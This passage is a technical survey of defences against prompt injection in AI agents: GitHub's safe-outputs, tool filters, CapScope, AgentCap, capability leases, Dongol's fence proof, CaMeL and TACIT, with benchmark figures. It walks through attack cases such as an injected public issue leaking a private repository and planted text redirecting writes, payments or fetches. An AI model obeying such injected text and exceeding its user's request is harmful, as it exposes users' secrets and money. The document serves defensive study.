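```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
  add-labels:
    max: 3
```

The agent reads the issue and produces a structured request, such as one to post a particular comment. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the system holds these requests until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks that the settings allow each type of request, enforces limits on the number of requests, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text. A job with permission to write to issues posts the comment. The agent never has that job's credential, and other programs hold the tokens the agent needs to reach its model and tools.

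Before anything is posted, a second AI model also checks the requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this model can't write either and only returns pass or fail. If it fails the requests, the workflow stops without making any changes.

An agent controlled by an attacker could request a thousand comments, but this workflow would post at most one. The agent can't delete the repository, the project's store of code, because no job carries out that request. It can't see the result of a write and try something else in the same run, because writing starts only after the agent has finished.

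Leaving out the `safe-outputs` section doesn't make a workflow read-only. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says the agent can then request one new issue per run, unless the programmer turns this off.

The fixed limits do not ensure that a comment is true. An agent could post a single polite comment, with no web address, that tells users to install a harmful program. The second model might detect this, but it reads text that a compromised agent wrote and could be misled too.

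The agent normally proposes code changes in a pull request, which somebody can review before merging. But a programmer can also allow GitHub's system to merge pull requests automatically once they pass certain checks, an option that is still experimental. Other permitted outputs assign an issue to a coding agent or start another workflow. In both cases, the first agent's text goes to another agent or workflow, which may have wider permissions.

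The design also depends on sensible read permissions. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on a workflow that could read a private repository. *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (Expert Insights, 2026) reported that the researchers posted an issue in a public repository, and its text led the agent to read the private repository and publish its contents. GitHub's documentation warns that checks on outputs don't make up for overly broad permissions. For example, limiting the agent to one comment gives little protection if the secret fits in that comment. A workflow that answers strangers in public should be able to read only public material, unless another control stops it from publishing once it has read an untrusted issue.

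The support company could copy this separation. A would fill in a form with a ticket number, one of six categories and a summary in its own words. A separate program would send the number and category to B, and the summary only to employees. A prompt injection could still make A choose the category "double charge" for ticket 17, but B's payment code would check the billing records, find no double charge and block the payment. The employees would still have to judge whether the summary was true.

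## Capability controls built for AI agents and how they perform

The support company can give agent A a fixed set of tools because A always does the same job. A general-purpose assistant gets a different task each time. Permissions that cover every task it might get are too broad for the one it is doing, and an injection can use the extra permissions. Researchers have therefore built systems that set an agent's permissions for each task or tool call. They have tested how many attacks these systems stop and how many legitimate tasks they disrupt.

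### Removing the tools a task doesn't need

The simplest of these systems is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model picks the tools the user's request requires, and the harness removes the rest. If the user wants a summary of her emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o on simulated email, chat, travel and banking accounts. The benchmark combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. With the tool filter, the attacker succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Without a defence, similar attacks succeeded in 45% to 48%, though those figures come from a separate comparison of ways to word the attack.

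The filter did well because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacker wanted the agent to write something, such as an email. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack. An agent that has to answer an email needs a tool for sending email, and an injection can make it write to somebody else. The filter also fails if the agent can't choose its tools until it has read something. In a long conversation, an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tool the attack needs.

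Later tests had similar results. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's results for 76 tasks. The tool filter let through 6.5% of attacks. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. A classifier that looks for injections let through 7.9% of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks with it. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that adding a tool filter to Gemini CLI, a coding agent, stopped many attacks and that the agent still produced a patch every time, but it calls the filter a partial fix.

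### CapScope: separate permissions for each subagent

A coding agent has to write files for almost any task, so a tool filter can't remove its write tool. CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built, limits which files an agent may write and sets different limits for each agent when several work on a task together.

In CapScope a capability is a pair. It consists of a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and a condition on the arguments, for example:

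```
Cap[Write, path is inside src/]
```

The harness runs an agent's call only if the agent has a capability with the right type of effect and a condition that the call's arguments satisfy. It keeps these capabilities where no model can edit them. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities aren't unforgeable references, since the model still names files with strings.

A separate model call predicts which permissions the whole task will require, using the user's request and the names of the project's files but not their contents. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as an upper limit before any agent reads text that could contain an injection. An agent that delegates part of the task can pass on only permissions within that limit.

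Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. The ceiling allows agents to read the project, write in `src/` and run two testing commands. The coordinating agent starts a "runner" to run the tests and gives it only these capabilities:

```
Cap[Read, path is inside tests/]
Cap[Exec, command begins with pytest]
```

Somebody has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that the new one belongs in `src/auth/keys.py`. The runner acts on the message and tries to write the file, but the harness refuses because the runner has no write capability. A list of forbidden files wouldn't have stopped this, since the path looks like that of any other source file. A single policy for the whole task wouldn't have stopped it either, because it would have to allow writes in `src/` for the "patcher", the agent that repairs the code.

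Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid injections in five kinds of place and ran every combination three times, which made 75 runs for each arrangement:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| a fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
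| one policy for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked almost no attacks because the injections involved ordinary project work, which the list allowed. CapScope blocked far more attacks than the per-task policy did, and the agents completed as many repairs. All three attacks that got through came from `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be broader than a subtask requires, and that an injection can influence which permissions the coordinating agent requests for a subagent.

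The model spent some of the extra time trying again after a refusal, though the test didn't show how much. It attempted the attack in 34 of the CapScope runs and tried again in 27 of them. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit. These results come from one model, qwen3.5-flash, and a stronger one might waste less time.

CapScope's limit on writing also has a large gap. `pytest` runs the project's own code, so a runner without the write capability can still change files if somebody has planted code in the tests to do so. The harness would detect only a permitted command. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope therefore still needs a sandbox around the commands it runs.

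### AgentCap: tokens that can only shrink

Suresh and Gao's AgentCap issues permission for each call. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, a digitally signed record of which agent may do what, to which resource, until when and how many times. A separate gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call. The rule for transferring money includes these conditions:

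| Part of the rule | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| purpose the agent declares | paying a bill or sending a payment |
| trust score, based on the agent's past calls | at least 0.8 |
| token the agent must already hold | a valid one for checking the balance |
| lifetime of the new token | 30 seconds |
| number of transfers | one |
| recipient | an account that appears in text the policy trusts, such as the user's request |

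Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent reads a record of past transactions that contains an injected instruction. The model then requests a transfer to the attacker's account and gives bill payment as the purpose. This passes the purpose check, which offers little protection because the model supplies the purpose. The engine still does not issue a token, because the attacker's account number appears only in the transaction record, which the policy marks as untrusted. If the user had named that account, the payment would have gone through.

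An agent can delegate a token to a helper. Writing the helper's version with a prime, the rules are:

```
action' = action        resource' = resource
budget' ≤ budget        expiry' ≤ expiry        depth' < depth
```

`depth` is the number of times agents can still pass the token on. It falls with each delegation, so no chain can go on forever. The helper never gets more uses or more time than the agent that delegated to it.

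Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from a newer version of AgentDojo and 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
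| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

With no attack, GPT-4o completed 3 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with AgentCap than without it, and GPT-5.4 completed 7 fewer. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to say something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument or a source of text that the policy should have marked but didn't.

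Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tools' definitions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the tests. A company can't read its users' future requests, so its policies might fit less well. Progent, an earlier system, has a model write the policy for each task. In the same test with GPT-4o, when there was no attack, agents using Progent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap, because the generated policies often refused unanticipated arguments.

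The trust score could let an injection stop the agent from paying bills, even if the injection can't steal any money. The score starts at 0.8, the minimum that the rule above requires for payments, and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious call, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. A normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. By the published formula, the agent would need 79 normal calls after that one refusal before it could pay anyone again.

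### Leases with one source for each field

AgentCap checks selected arguments against trusted text in general. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) also specifies which text may supply which part of a permission. It distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool definitions, and whatever the agent finds while it works. A capability lease is a short-lived permission for one operation, and each of its fields may come from only one source.

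In their example, a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue in the repository `org/proj`. The lease for the last step includes these fields:

| Field | Value | The only source allowed |
|---|---|---|
| repository | `org/proj` | the user's request |
| procedure | extract, save, report | workflow instructions |
| arguments the tool accepts | those of `create_issue` | the tool's definition |
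| text of the issue | tables from the PDFs | what the agent finds |

One PDF contains hidden text with an instruction to create the issue in `attacker/repo`. A model drafts the lease and may well copy that name into it. Ordinary code then looks for the name in the user's request, doesn't find it and refuses the call. The check also helps without an attack, for example if the model mistakes a table heading for a repository name. A valid lease covers one issue and expires after the agent uses it.

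The tests replayed recorded events from four benchmarks without running live agents. The checker accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events it should have treated as violations, and it passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate behavior. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, which supports their claim that the separation matters. They haven't measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent, how long the checks take, or what an attacker who knows the rules could do.

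### Checking what a tool really does

All three of these systems control which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, but they rely on the tool to do what its definition says. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, examine the tool's code. Their example is `write_file`, whose description says that it writes text to a file. The code also sends a record of each call, including the length of the text, to a service that collects statistics. An automatic analysis finds both effects:

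```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

This summary describes the same kind of thing as MCP's annotations, but it comes from the code and doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

The analysis can't tell which path the tool will be given, so on its own it would have to assume that the tool could write anywhere. The tool's developer therefore wraps the write in a small sandbox that receives new limits with each call, and the analysis confirms that the wrapper is there. Suppose the user asks the agent to edit a file in a confidential project, under a policy that allows writing in `~/workspace` and forbids sending anything over the network. The harness blocks the call to `write_file` because the tool also sends statistics, which the summary lists as a network effect with no sandbox around it. If the developer removes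 the statistics, the harness allows the call, and the sandbox allows writes only in `~/workspace`.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in two versions, one that did what the user wanted and one that had an unwanted effect. Their method made the right decision in all six cases. A single sandbox around the whole tool server was right in three, no better than no protection. The sandbox blocked a user-requested change to a settings file and allowed an API key to be sent to GitHub. Six cases are too few to estimate an attack success rate, and the paper has no figures for speed.

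The test also assumed that someone supplies a correct policy for each call. A remote server would have to prove that it runs the analyzed code. The prototype works on tools written in Rust, but many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyze reliably. The prototype can limit which websites a tool contacts, but it can't distinguish reading a post from publishing one on the same site.

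### A proof about removing tools after a read

Tests like these cover only the attacks that were tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines what it means for an agent to be secure against every injection of a certain kind and proves which designs meet that definition.

One of the designs is the "leaky summariser". Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the agent follows this plan:

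```
1. read Alice's account number
2. read the email
3. summarise the email
```

The agent has two tools, `Inbox` for reading email and `Fetch` for opening web pages. An email contains an instruction to fetch a web address on the attacker's site, with Alice's account number at the end of the address. If the model obeys, the attacker can read the number in the request.

In the "fenced summariser", a monitor takes `Fetch` away as soon as the agent reads the email:

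```
tools before the email:  {Fetch, Inbox}
tools after the email:   {Inbox}
```

The model can still ask to fetch the page, but the monitor refuses. Alice loses nothing because the plan never uses `Fetch`.

It would be too strict to call an agent insecure whenever an outsider learns something private. An assistant that arranges meetings has to tell people when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak between two possible secrets means that the attacker sends the same text in both cases and sees different results. The agent is secure if:

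```
the real agent leaks between secrets s1 and s2
  ⇒ the reference agent leaks between s1 and s2
```

The attacker may have to send the reference agent different text to get the same leak. For the meeting assistant, the injection "send your calendar" doesn't count against the agent, because it reveals only what an honest request for a meeting would. An injection that gets the assistant to add a password reset code does count. The leaky summariser fails the definition because its reference agent never sends anything, whatever the secret is.

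The fence theorem says that every plan is secure in this sense if the monitor removes every tool an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. Dongol checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Its main conditions are:

- The user's request fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a trusted program carries it out.
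- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- Each injection leads to a single call, and the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps.
- No tool returns data that depends on what the agent asked, as a search engine would.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, including the support agent and most agents on the market. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes a file without leaking anything doesn't violate the definition. A fence around the deleting tool would still stop that call, since the monitor blocks the tool for any purpose, but showing this requires a separate argument.

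Removing a tool prevents leaks only if it happens early enough. Dongol proves that an agent can still leak data if it removes the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, because it may already hold private data from an earlier session. Approval by a person can also fail. If Alice approves "the next message", an injected instruction can make the agent use her approval for a different message. Approving the exact text prevents this.

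A task that requires sending a reply after reading an email can't use a fence around the sending tool. The definition doesn't capture this problem because the reference agent loses the same ability. Dongol points out that even a monitor that refuses everything counts as secure, so a proof of this kind doesn't show whether the agent still works.

### Following data as well as calls

CaMeL, a system from 2025, lets an agent keep its sending tool but restricts what it may send and to whom. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. One model writes a plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

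Suppose an employee asks such an agent to email the customer who wrote ticket 17. The plan might be:

```python
ticket  = read_ticket(17)
address = extract(ticket, "the customer's email address")
reply   = extract(ticket, "a one-line summary")
send_email(address, reply)
```

The model behind `extract` reads the ticket. If the ticket contains an injection, the model may return the wrong address, but it can't add a line to the plan. The interpreter records that `address` came from text a stranger wrote. A policy can then block private data from being sent there, or require an address from the customer's account.

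A facet can include or omit `send_email`, but limiting methods can't separate harmful emails from useful ones, which look much alike. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes: one that permits email can't stop an injection from sending secrets in a plausible message. For an agent that has to write something, tracking data therefore adds a check on whether particular values may go into a call the agent is allowed to make.

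The method has drawbacks. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that tool descriptions must say exactly what each tool returns. Private information can also leak through the plan's choices. In Dongol's example, a plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on an answer from the second model. Both numbers are harmless constants, but which one is sent can reveal the answer. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this.

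Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have a compiler do the checking. Their system, TACIT, makes the agent write its actions as Scala code and uses Scala's capture checking to reject code that could leak data. It wraps private files in a type called `Classified`:

```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(s => s.length)               // allowed
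key.map(s => { out.write(s); s })    // compile error
println(key)                         // agent sees Classified(****)
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden text and keeps the result hidden. It accepts only functions with an empty capture set, so the compiler rejects the third line, where the function uses the file `out`. The last line shows the key on the user's screen but gives the agent only asterisks. If the agent needs a summary of a private document, it can ask a separate trusted model, whose answer is also hidden from the agent.

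Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were each tested with 131 attempts to extract secrets. With `Classified`, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, secrets leaked in 2 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5, mostly when the user's own request was malicious.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with two models that CaMeL's developers had used. Each system let through one attack in 1,926. In TACIT's case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted another hotel's name, which AgentDojo counts as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable, which seems generous given the gaps on some tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, agents completed 53% of office tasks under TACIT and 81% under CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they completed 64% of travel tasks under TACIT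 and 1% under CaMeL.

TACIT doesn't check whether the agent's answers are right or protect against leaks through timing. If the agent may start other programs, the compiler can't check what those programs do, so the protection depends on which commands are permitted. CapScope has the same gap with `pytest`.

### What the protection costs in lost tasks

These figures come from different tests, so they can't rank the systems, but they do show what each one gained and lost:

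| System | Attack success, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| tool filter, GPT-4o | 45–48%, 7.5% | 67%, 70% (2026 recount) |
| CapScope, qwen3.5-flash | 63%, 4% | 96%, 91% |
| AgentCap on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 46%, 5% | 81%, 78% |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 8%, 0% | 88%, 90% |
| strict list of payees, Claude Fable 5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

Protection doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models completed slightly more tasks when they wrote Scala for TACIT than when they called tools in the usual way. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to the compiler's error messages and the clearer format of the tools' results. On a set of real programming problems, the one model they tested did slightly worse with TACIT, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

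The lost tasks are often ones that whoever wrote the policy, human or model, did not foresee. The last row of the table comes from *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that checks each payment against a fixed list. The gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which accounts for the whole drop from 100% to 80%. The two recent models in that test, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had resisted every attack without the gateway, so by the benchmark's measure it only made their results worse. It did block seven calls that the attacker wanted and the models attempted.

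That is weak evidence that better models will make such controls unnecessary, because the test had only 20 cases for each arrangement and one type of attack. In AgentDojo, a third of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 when it had no protection. A model that resists an attack can also fail to do the user's task. Claude Fable 5 did nothing the attacker wanted, but with an injection present and no gateway it completed none of the users' tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 60%.

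A failed task can also be easier to put right than a successful attack. If the support company's refund bot refuses a valid refund, the customer complains and an employee pays her the next day, but money sent to a thief is usually gone. A control that makes one task in twenty fail and stops nearly every attack is therefore worth using for payments and deletions, though it may not be for an agent that only drafts text for an employee to check.

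Some of the failed tasks would also be easy to fix. Bouras and colleagues turned off user approval during their tests, so a refusal always went back to the model. Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out permission to write the source file. A developer at the keyboard could have granted it. In two others, the runner suggested the right change, but the suggestion never reached the agent that was allowed to make it. In the remaining three, the tests were passing when time ran out.
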